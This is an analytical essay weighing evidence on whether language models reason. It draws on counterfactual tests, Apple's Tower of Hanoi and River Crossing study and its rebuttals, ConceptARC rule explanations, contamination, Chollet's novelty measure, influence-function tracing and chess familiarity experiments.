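(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A model with a 1% error rate has about a 4.9% chance of answering 300 questions in a row correctly. After such a run, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no more than about 1%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions, so it takes about 3,000 correct answers in a row to lower it to 0.1%. An error rate of 1% over 10⁴⁰ sums would mean 10³⁸ wrong answers.

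A faulty method can easily pass such a test. Imagine one that adds by columns but loses any carry that has to pass through four columns in a row whose digits add up to 9. In a random sum, a column's two digits add up to 10 or more, and so start a carry, with probability 0.45. Each of the next four columns adds up to 9 with probability 0.1. In a 20-digit sum, the run can start in any of 16 columns, so the error rate is about

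16 × 0.45 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.0007

or one sum in 1,400. The method would pass the 300-question test about four times in five, yet it would get 99,999 + 1 wrong every time.

The bound also applies only to the population the tester sampled. Nine-tenths of the numbers with up to 20 digits have exactly 20, so a random test would include almost none of the small sums that people do in shops. It would not measure accuracy on 30-digit numbers or sums written out in words.

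It's clear what a random addition problem would be, but there is no list of all the problems that call for reasoning, so nobody can draw 300 of them at random. A benchmark contains the problems its makers chose or could find, and a model may do much worse on altered versions of them. The behavioral criterion requires right answers over "a suitable range", and a high score on a benchmark doesn't show that its problems cover such a range.

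### Lookup or representation

Yetman treats lookup as a serious explanation of how language models behave. A lookup table stores an answer for each input it covers, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12. The rival explanation is that the network has representations, internal states that stand in for features of the problem. Yetman counts a state as a representation of a feature if it carries information about the feature that the system can use, using that information makes the system's behavior robust to small changes in conditions, and the state helps cause the behavior.

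These explanations lead to different predictions about unfamiliar inputs. K. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on move sequences from the board game Othello without telling it the rules. At its best, it made legal moves 99.99% of the time. They then retrained it on data that excluded a quarter of the possible games and tested it on ordinary games. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, which would be hard to explain if it were looking up stored sequences.

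Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested a language model on colors. They gave it 60 numerical color codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colors from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. They then reassigned the names to different codes in a way that preserved the distances and directions between colors, so the new pairs were unlikely to have been in the training data. The model scored 36%. When they reassigned the names at random, it scored 13%.

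The model was wrong most of the time, so it would hardly meet the behavioral criterion for naming colors. But its score is good evidence against lookup, because a memorized list of color names would not have helped once the names had moved. A perfect score on sums below 1,000, however, would not be evidence against lookup.

Yetman concludes that models sometimes use lookup and sometimes don't, but denies that flexible behavior proves that a system has representations, saying there is "no such thing as a diagnostic behavior". Suppose Maha is driving home along a memorized route when her partner asks her to pick up the children from school. She arrives home with them. She may have used a map, on her phone or in her head, but she may also have tried every road until she found the school, or followed a rule that she knew would get her there, such as taking every second right turn. Coming home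 without the children wouldn't show that she had no map, since the roads might have been closed.

That is too strong if it means behavior can't rule anything out, since Yetman's own case against lookup in Othello-GPT rests on the model's behavior. But ruling out lookup still leaves many other possibilities. Millière and Buckner describe a subtler suspicion, that models interpolate, or handle a new question by blending what they memorized from similar ones. Counting table entries can't exclude this, because interpolation doesn't require a separate entry for every question.

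### When someone can check the result

For many purposes, it may not matter how a system gets its answers. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example of AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures. It relies on complex statistical associations that nobody understands, but it seems to work. If language models can do the same for mathematics, people might just use them and verify the results. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, also thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do.

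This is a good argument for using the results. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, or have a program such as Lean check it, and a valid proof is valid even if a model found it by luck. But the argument doesn't show that right answers amount to reasoning. Biologists, for example, can use AlphaFold's predictions without deciding whether AlphaFold reasons.

Mitchell also gives the reply that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust these systems even in fields where they can't verify the results. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, similarly wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that "reasoning".

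Knowing how a system reaches its answers gives us grounds for trusting it on cases that nobody has tested. If we know that a machine adds by columns and always carries correctly, we can expect it to get 30-digit sums right. A perfect record on 20-digit sums would be much weaker evidence. We could always check the sums, but a doctor who asks a model about a patient with an unusual combination of symptoms may not find out whether the diagnosis was right until after the treatment, if at all. She can't tell from the model's record on ordinary patients how often it is wrong about patients like this one.

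## What do changed versions of a test show?

Testers can learn how a system handles unusual cases by changing ordinary ones. For example, a tester who suspects that a model fails to carry across many digits could change 12,345 + 1 to 99,999 + 1 and check the answer.

Testers usually either alter something that shouldn't matter to a reasoner, such as the names in a word problem, or keep the rules the same and raise the number of steps. They then try to infer from the pattern of errors how the answers were produced. A pupil who solves a problem about Sophie's apples by subtracting will also solve it when the apples are Omar's. If she gets only Sophie's version right, she may just have remembered the answer.

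### Performance and competence

That inference can go wrong, and the distinction in cognitive science between performance and competence helps explain why. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes performance as what a subject does on a test, and competence as the general ability the test is meant to measure. A pupil who has seen the answer key can perform well without the competence, and a pupil who knows how to subtract can perform badly by copying a number down wrong.

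A high score doesn't prove that a model has a general ability. A model that does have one may still score low on a changed test because the change made the question harder to understand or the answer too long to write out. Much of the argument about changed tests is over whether the testers ruled out these other explanations.

The distinction between competence and performance matters most for the algorithmic criterion, because a procedure is a kind of competence. Under the behavioral criterion, a wrong answer counts against the model whatever its cause, as long as the changed problem is within the suitable range.

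### Tests of GPT-4 and its contemporaries

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested models on counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with one of the usual assumptions changed, such as addition in another base. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine. In base nine, the ones column adds up to nine, so you write 0 and carry 1, and the next column then also adds up to nine. Someone who understands carrying only has to carry at nine instead of ten.

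Wu and colleagues tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 on 11 such tasks. The models did substantially worse on the changed versions, even when prompted to think step by step, though in most cases still better than chance. Wu and colleagues also checked separately whether a model had understood the new condition. For addition, a check might ask which number follows 8 in base nine. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so misunderstanding doesn't explain most of its errors. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) interprets the results as showing that the models had some abstract ability but often relied on narrow procedures that don't transfer easily.

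A person would also make more mistakes in base nine, because they have had less practice with it. The gap is therefore better evidence that practice affects a model's performance than that the model has no general method. Later models may have a similar weakness. Beger and colleagues report preliminary experiments with puzzles about colored grids, which models usually receive as grids of digits. The choice of digit for each color is arbitrary, but the models seemed overfitted to the standard digits.

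In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) increased the number of steps instead. One task was long multiplication, which breaks down into single-digit products, carries and sums. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell toward zero as the numbers grew. They argued that models match pieces of worked calculations from their training data instead of learning the whole procedure, and that errors in early steps cause errors in later ones. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, have since managed much longer sequences of steps. By 2025 one of them could reliably solve a puzzle that takes 31 moves, though it failed on larger versions.

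*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) turned questions from a popular set of grade-school word problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. The same model's score varied from one version to another, and it fell when the numbers changed. Adding a clause that was irrelevant to the answer caused the largest drops, of up to 65%. In a problem about counting the kiwis a boy picked over three days, some models subtracted the five that were described as a bit smaller than average.

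That looks like a habit of using every number given, but a pupil who subtracted the small kiwis might have misunderstood the question rather than failed to reason about it, because school problems rarely mention a number for no reason. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also lost accuracy, though less than most. On a harder test of a similar kind, reasoning models from 2025 did worse on that year's edition of an American mathematics competition than on the 2024 edition, possibly because the older problems had leaked into their training data. People did better on the 2025 edition.

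### Apple's puzzles

Several of the same researchers wrote the most disputed of these studies, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They chose four puzzles because they could change the size of each one without changing its rules.

- *Tower of Hanoi*: disks of different sizes sit in a stack on one of three pegs. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
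- *Checker Jumping*: n red and n blue checkers must swap places along a line with one empty space, by sliding and jumping forward. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- *River Crossing*: n actors and their n agents must cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless her own agent is there too.
- *Blocks World*: the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

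A simulator checked every move and, for Hanoi, accepted any legal solution, not just the shortest. Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3, taking 25 samples at each puzzle size. They also tested two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which differed by model and puzzle, the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although most of these models were far below their length limits.

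Shojaee and colleagues then wrote the solving procedure for Hanoi into the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy didn't improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found this surprising because discovering a method should take much more work than executing one. Critics replied that the models probably knew the famous Hanoi method already, so including it in the prompt added nothing. The team repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which they thought was less familiar, and got much the same result.

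This means the trouble is in execution. A model may be able to state a procedure and still fail to carry it out for long, so it is unclear whether the model has the procedure in the sense that the algorithmic criterion requires.

Solution length didn't predict failure across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing examples are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them. If this is right, the models' success depended partly on whether they had seen similar examples.

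### Did the test cause the failures?

Lawsen (2025) soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat with three seats. The test still scored every model as failing on those puzzles.

He was right, and Apple's team dropped those sizes from the revised paper. They kept their conclusion because their models had mostly failed from three pairs on, a size at which the puzzle can still be solved.

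Lawsen also argued that long solutions ran into output limits. He estimated ten tokens per move, so a solution for about 12 or 13 disks would fit in 64,000 tokens. But he acknowledged that most models had collapsed before nine disks, and to explain this he proposed that they were stopping early. In one replication, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

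Stopping early would explain an incomplete list of moves, but not a wrong move near the beginning. Shojaee and colleagues reply that on eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first failure typically came at around move 40. They also removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of an early wrong move by Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. On seven disks, it moved correctly up to move 22, then put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It continued with invalid moves and ended at move 63 with a statement that every disk had reached its destination, although seven disks take 127 moves and 63 is the correct number for six.

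To support his third objection, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of asking them to list all 32,767 moves. The models were nearly always right, though he admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. He concluded that they understood the solution and that Apple had tested their ability to write out a long list of moves.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard code for these puzzles is probably in the training data, so asking for it reveals little about reasoning. They compare the models to a student who complains about integrating by hand because software could do it. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see what the student understands.

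The Tower of Hanoi program works for any number of disks, so a model that writes it has stated a general procedure. But the model could be reproducing the program from memory. A more informative test would change the puzzle's rules, as Wu and colleagues changed the number base, and ask for a program that no textbook contains.

### Later runs

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) retested both disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep answer length from causing failures, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still struggled at around eight. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks on. The copies mostly avoided illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

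Results on River Crossing were very different once the test included only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with 100 pairs and four seats, but had trouble with four or five pairs and three seats. The 100-pair puzzle is easy because one actor and her agent can ferry every other pair across, bringing the boat back each time, so no actor is ever separated from her agent. This takes 197 trips, but the solver only has to find one step and repeat it. With five pairs and three seats, hardly any sequence of trips works.

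Dividing the work into smaller steps can make much larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles solvable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that samples several answers at each small step and accepts one when it is far enough ahead in votes. The system solved the puzzle with twenty disks, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake. An ordinary program split up the task and counted the votes, so the result shows that a model can make the individual moves reliably with help, not that it can complete the whole sequence alone.

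In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested a group of models, including the newer GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles of this type, three of them Apple's. They report that accuracy fell sharply across the puzzles once they passed a certain size, often by more than 50%. The preprint's details call for some caution, because it lists parameter counts for closed models whose makers don't publish them.

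Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were wrong and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 on don't have the problem, but added that "it would be interesting to revisit those results". Nobody seems to have published such a test yet. GPT-5 Pro is older than GPT-5.5, so the results of Utsho and colleagues don't contradict him. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the magazine that Apple had exposed a limit on how many steps a model's training lets it follow, and that newer models seem to have raised this limit, though unevenly. If so, a model that succeeds on ten disks could still fail on fifteen.

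### What a sudden collapse means

Utsho and colleagues expect a model that truly follows an algorithm to get worse gradually as problems grow, and one that matches patterns to fail abruptly. But their own formula tells against this. If a solver makes each move correctly with probability p, its chance of finishing L moves without a slip is about

p^L

Suppose it follows the right procedure and slips once in a thousand moves, so p is 0.999.

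| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of no slip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Adding four disks cuts accuracy from 77% to 2%, although the solver uses the same procedure throughout. We should expect a sudden collapse from a slightly unreliable reasoner on this puzzle, because the number of moves doubles with every disk.

The position of the first mistake is stronger evidence against a stable general procedure than the collapse itself. If mistakes were equally likely at every move, failed attempts at eight disks would go wrong at about move 120 on average. The models Apple tested typically went wrong at around move 40. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed before move 50 on 12 disks, but got past move 100 on ten. A constant error rate wouldn't produce either result, so something about the larger puzzle must have made the model less reliable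 from early on. Yet for someone who knows the method, choosing the next move in Hanoi is no harder with 12 disks than with ten.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness in choosing tokens caused the collapse. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, it collapsed at eight disks. With the usual randomness, it solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

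### Asking for the rule

All these studies infer a model's process from its errors. Beger and colleagues instead looked for bad processes behind right answers by asking models to state the rule they had used. They took 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a set built around simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. The researchers judged each stated rule against the one the puzzle's designers intended.

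In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each color, and removing the first two. This rule fit all the examples, but it treated arbitrary color codes as meaningful and gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the color in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer by counting how often each number appeared, taking the rarest numbers, and choosing the second smallest of those.

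OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles when it received the grids as digits and could run Python code, slightly more than the 73% for people. But for about 27% of its correct answers, the rule it gave was unintended or wrong. The figure was about the same for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people.

When the models received pictures instead of digits, the gap reversed, and they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. o3's share of correct grids fell to 29.2%, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% and produced the correct grid for 5.8%. Grid accuracy alone would therefore overstate the models' grasp of the concepts with digits and understate it with pictures.

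The rule a model states may not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the answer grid in over 90% of the cases they examined, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the rule produced the grid. The comparison with people is weaker because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those were unintended, the share of unintended rules for people would be 26% instead of 7%. People also saw pictures while the models in this comparison saw digits, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would use the same shortcuts.

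A system that followed an unintended rule, such as sorting shapes by size and breaking ties by number, would still be carrying out a procedure with definite steps. It would arguably be reasoning, though about the wrong features. Beger and colleagues say they don't consider such rules incorrect. Their study counts against the claim that high scores show humanlike abstraction, which is narrower than the claim that the models reason.

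Another way to detect a wrong or accidental rule is to test it on more grids, since it should fail on some of them. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to publicly downloadable models. The highest average score was 63.5%, but even the best model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model had an independent 63.5% chance on every grid, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time, so the successes are concentrated in certain puzzles. The models seem to have found a dependable rule for some puzzles and, for many others, a rule that works on only some grids.

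### People under changed conditions

Errors on changed problems are evidence that a model lacks a general procedure only if someone who had the procedure would have avoided them, and people often make such errors too. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. People choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most get it wrong (the answer is the vowel and the odd number). Most people get it right when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age and the cards show drinks and ages, although the logic is the same.

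People generally take this to show that much human reasoning depends on its subject matter, not that humans can't reason. The same conclusion should apply to fragile models unless they differ from humans in some further way. On a strict view, a reasoner's rule must work the same way whatever the premises are about, so the failures would count against both humans and models.

However, the same changes don't always affect models and people alike. Beger and colleagues cite studies of analogies between strings of letters, in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on variations that made no difference to people. Such a result suggests that the models used a different method from people, possibly a worse one, but it doesn't show that they had no method.

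Passing every changed version of a test is better evidence that a model has learned a general procedure, but the model could instead have learned many narrow ones. Once researchers publish a template for altering names and numbers, a developer can generate millions of altered problems and train on them. The model will then do well on that kind of change whether it has learned to ignore names or has only seen enough of them, so testers will have to find a change that the developer didn't anticipate.

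## Must the problem be new to the model?

Because developers can train models on changed problems too, some researchers hold that only success on problems unlike the training data shows reasoning. Their argument comes largely from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), in which François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defined intelligence rather than reasoning.

### Buying a high score

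Chollet argues that skill at a task doesn't demonstrate intelligence, because a developer can produce the skill by building knowledge of the task into the program or by supplying more training data. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that she is good at learning, since nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer this about IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, because its makers had programmed it to play chess.

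Another of his examples is a program that stores situations from a video game with a good move for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and makes the move stored with it. With enough stored situations, it could master any game for which its developer can generate unlimited data. But storing more situations never makes it better at handling one unlike any it has stored.

A fair test must control for both built-in knowledge and practice, and the problems must be new to the developer as well as to the program. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Chollet says that in such cases the developer solves the problem in the abstract, and the program only records the solution.

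He also proposes a measure of how much novelty a test contains. Let H(s) be the length of the shortest program that produces s, and H(s | t) the length of the shortest program that produces s when it gets t for free. The "generalization difficulty" of a task is then

H(test solution | training solution) / H(test solution)

The training solution is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and the test solution is the shortest one that does well enough on the test. The difficulty is zero if the training solution passes the test, and about one if it doesn't help at all.

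In Chollet's illustration, a program learns to label points on a line. It is given −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true", and the shortest rule that fits is that numbers above zero are true. The next point, −0.1, is also true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one would have labeled it correctly. This makes the measure slightly awkward as a test for reasoning, because the longer program succeeds by storing its data.

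Nobody can calculate this quantity for a language model, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program and the companies behind the leading models don't publish their training data.

### Degrees of novelty

A question can be more or less new to a model. Take questions about the slope of a line, which is how far the line rises for each unit it moves to the right.

- *The same item*: the training data contain the question "What is the slope of the line through (1, 2) and (3, 8)?" and its answer, 3.
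- *New numbers in a known template*: the points are now (17, 5) and (23, 41). The line rises 36 while moving 6 to the right, so the slope is 6.
- *A known procedure in a new domain*: in an invented country, a hat with 17 feathers costs 5 coins and one with 23 feathers costs 41. Every extra feather adds the same amount to the price. The amount is again 6 coins, but the question doesn't mention lines or slopes.
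- *A procedure found nowhere in the data*: the training data never show anyone dividing one change by another, and the model has to work out that it should.

If only the numbers are new, the model can't have stored the answer, but it may have stored a template with blanks for the numbers. The hat question rules out a template that works only for lines, though the model may have been trained on many similar questions, such as ones about the price of one more apple. Nobody can test whether a current chatbot would invent the slope formula, because many web pages already explain slopes. A researcher would have to train a model on text that doesn't mention slopes, or choose a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

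Even then, whether a procedure is "found nowhere in the data" depends on how finely we divide it into steps. A model that had never seen a slope calculated would still have seen subtraction and division, and its new procedure would combine them. Mathematicians also build new proofs largely from known steps.

Testers often can't tell how new their questions are, because benchmark questions and answers get into the training data, a problem called contamination. Melanie Mitchell's *Can Large Language Models Reason?* describes a check by Horace He, then a student at Cornell. GPT-4 solved all ten programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and none of the ten published later. This comparison requires no access to the training data, but each group had only ten problems, and the later ones may have been harder.

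### Near the data or far from it

Statisticians distinguish interpolation, or estimating between known cases, from extrapolation, or estimating beyond them. Someone who knows the temperature at noon and at two o'clock interpolates to estimate it at one, and extrapolates to estimate it at six. Skeptics often say that language models only interpolate. But unlike with times of day, it isn't obvious what "between" means for questions.

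Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used a standard geometric definition. Interpolation occurs when a new point lies inside the convex hull of the training points. In two dimensions, the hull is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around pins at those points. They cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds roughly

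2^(d/2) / d

For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points. Even a small picture has more than 100 dimensions, one for each pixel. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that today's networks practically always extrapolate, so extrapolation is not a sign of poor performance.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but thinks it was measured in the wrong space. A town halfway along a curved road is between the two ends by road, though it isn't on the straight line that joins them. He trained networks to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, then compressed the 128 numbers in their last hidden layer to four or eight, which was enough to preserve the networks' accuracy. In that smaller space, most new pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. Whether a picture fell inside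 the hull was a poor guide to accuracy, which depended more on how close the picture was to individual training pictures.

So a picture can lie outside the training data in one space and inside it in another. "Far from the training data" has no meaning until we choose a measure of similarity, so Millière and Buckner define interpolation relative to "an appropriate notion of similarity". The hat question is far from a geometry textbook if we compare their wording, but close to one if we compare the procedures they call for. On the procedural measure, someone who applies modus ponens to a new subject is interpolating, so even if models "only interpolate", it would not follow that they don't reason.

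One way to measure memorization is to compare a model's predictions with the wording of its training data. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes a simple predictor that finds the longest stretch of the preceding text that also occurs in the training data, then bases its prediction on what came next there. The more closely a model's probabilities follow this predictor's, the more the model counts as memorizing. According to *Too Big to Think* (2025), Wang and others found that this kind of memorization helps on tasks that depend on knowledge, while reasoning tasks benefit from departing from it. Researchers can apply the measure only to models whose training data they can search.

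### Tracing answers to documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, at the language model developer Cohere and several universities, had access to such data. Their paper, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), examines which training documents made a model's answers more likely. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and gave each one 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, slopes or linear equations, and the models wrote out their steps.

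The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, train the model again and see what changes. That would be far too expensive for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect with a formula:

influence of x ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, L(x, θ) is the model's prediction error on document x, and f is a score based on the probability of the model's answer. ∇ marks how L and f respond to small changes in the parameters. H (not Chollet's H) describes how the overall training error curves around the current parameters, which determines how far the parameters would move if the document counted slightly more. To check the method, the researchers retrained a model after removing influential documents from a smaller training set. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed random documents.

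The researchers then ranked 5 million documents by influence for each question. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, this happened only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. Many of the intermediate results, such as 7 − 4 = 3, did appear in the 5 million documents, but in ones that ranked lower.

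The influential documents for mathematical questions usually showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included code or mathematics for finding a slope. A document that was influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for others, even though the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly didn't show this pattern, and neither did most of the control questions, which looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning.

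This is good evidence that the models weren't looking up answers to these questions, but it covers only new numbers in known templates. Documents that helped with slopes did not generally help with other kinds of mathematics. Ruis and colleagues also measured influence on the whole written solution, including its layout, so a document could count as influential even if it taught the model only how to set out a calculation. They acknowledge that formatting explains part of the pattern, but attribute most of it to the procedure.

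They also point out a more basic weakness, which is that the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data. The models may have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. They think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, especially since the influential documents they found were so relevant.

### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He thinks a model has seen so many examples of written steps that it can imitate them and combine them into a plausible result. "Most of the time they probably are not learning the algorithm," he said.

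The documents that Ruis and colleagues found are consistent with both accounts. Pages that explain slopes would influence a model whether it had learned to calculate slopes or had only learned what slope calculations look like. To tell these apart, researchers could vary how many similar examples the training data contain while keeping the required steps the same. A model that has learned the procedure should do about equally well on common and rare cases, while one that relies on approximate retrieval should get worse as similar examples become scarce. Mitchell mentions a study by Razeghi and others in which some early GPT-style models did arithmetic much better with numbers that were common in their training data.

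In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) ran such a test without seeing the training data. They made three sets of 500 chess positions. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between masters. The less familiar ones came from 20 random legal moves, ten by each side, and appeared nowhere in the database. For the least familiar set, they placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 for the best move and scored the replies with a chess program.

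Every model played worse as the positions became less familiar. On the scattered positions, models that used little or no written reasoning played no better than a player choosing legal moves at random. They also proposed illegal moves much more often, which is strong evidence against the view that they had learned the rules, because the rules are the same in every position.

However, the scattered positions differ in more than familiarity. Random placement can put the player to move in check, which makes most moves illegal. The models also ran mostly at their lowest reasoning settings, and more reasoning improved GPT-5's play. So the results are evidence of approximate retrieval in quick answers, but weaker evidence of what a model can do when it reasons at length.

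A more decisive experiment would retrain a model on data that include explanations of the rule but no worked examples for certain numbers. If the model handled those numbers as well as any others, approximate retrieval would be hard to defend. Its defenders would need to specify in advance what counts as similar, because otherwise they could explain any success by saying that the model had retrieved something similar.

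### New games and open problems

Researchers have also tried to make problems that no training data could contain. Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), uses colored-grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC. The puzzles require only knowledge close to what people are born with, so schooling helps little. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. A commercial system built on Gemini 3 Pro reached 54%, at $30 per puzzle, by repeatedly revising its solutions.

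*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) announced a change from fixed puzzles to hundreds of "never-before-seen" interactive environments, which became the benchmark described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Each environment is a small turn-based game without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. People could solve every environment, but the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

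Factors other than novelty may also have lowered those early scores. *ARC Prize 2025* lists exploration, planning and memory among the abilities the new format requires, so a system could fail by forgetting what it had learned about a game. It could also solve a game but score badly by taking too many actions.

High scores on such games can be hard to interpret too. A preview came out in July 2025, so developers could build similar games and train models on them. The models would then be tested on new games of a familiar type. Chollet had raised the same objection to earlier game benchmarks, whose level generators were available to developers. As long as a model's training data are secret, outsiders can't tell whether its developer trained it on similar games.

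An open mathematical problem seems safer, because no one has published a solution for a model to memorize. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, it did so in one attempt. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI indicated that the model had used its own chain of thought, without the proof-checking program Lean.

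The result makes it very unlikely that the model retrieved a finished proof. The model could still have assembled the proof from published techniques, but a human proof assembled that way would count as reasoning. Mathematicians would want to see the model's work and search its training data to judge how far it departed from its sources. OpenAI released only a summary of the chain of thought, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. When asked about the result, Kambhampati called these "wondrous times" but didn't give up his hypothesis.

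We also can't learn much from one famous success about how often a model fails. But failures on other open problems would be hard to interpret, because mathematicians can reason and haven't solved those problems either. Open problems are usually difficult as well as new, so failing to solve one doesn't show that novelty was the obstacle.

### Can someone reason about a familiar problem?

Suppose a mathematician reads a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, forgets it, and years later works out the same proof herself. She is surely reasoning, although the proof was in her "training data". Pleiss and colleagues define memorization as accurate performance on familiar problems, which would wrongly classify her work as memorization. They say that such performance comes "predominantly" from recall, but accuracy alone can't establish how the answers were produced.

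Reasoning also can't depend on whether the problem was missing from the training data. Two networks could in principle end up with exactly the same parameters even though only one was trained on the proof. Given the same question, they would carry out exactly the same arithmetic, so it would be odd to say that only one of them was reasoning.

Novelty therefore seems to be a requirement for good evidence of reasoning rather than for reasoning itself. A correct answer to a new problem is unlikely to come from memory, so it is better evidence that the model worked the problem out. The model may also work out a familiar problem, but we can't tell from the answer whether it did.

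Someone who thinks reasoning requires novelty could answer that reasoning means working out what to do without being told. A clerk who fills in a tax return from a checklist isn't reasoning about tax law, though whoever wrote the checklist was. Chollet similarly says that a program that merely encodes an engineer's solution is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof. He also denies that a sorting program that has been proved correct "generalizes" to new lists, because nothing about those lists is uncertain.

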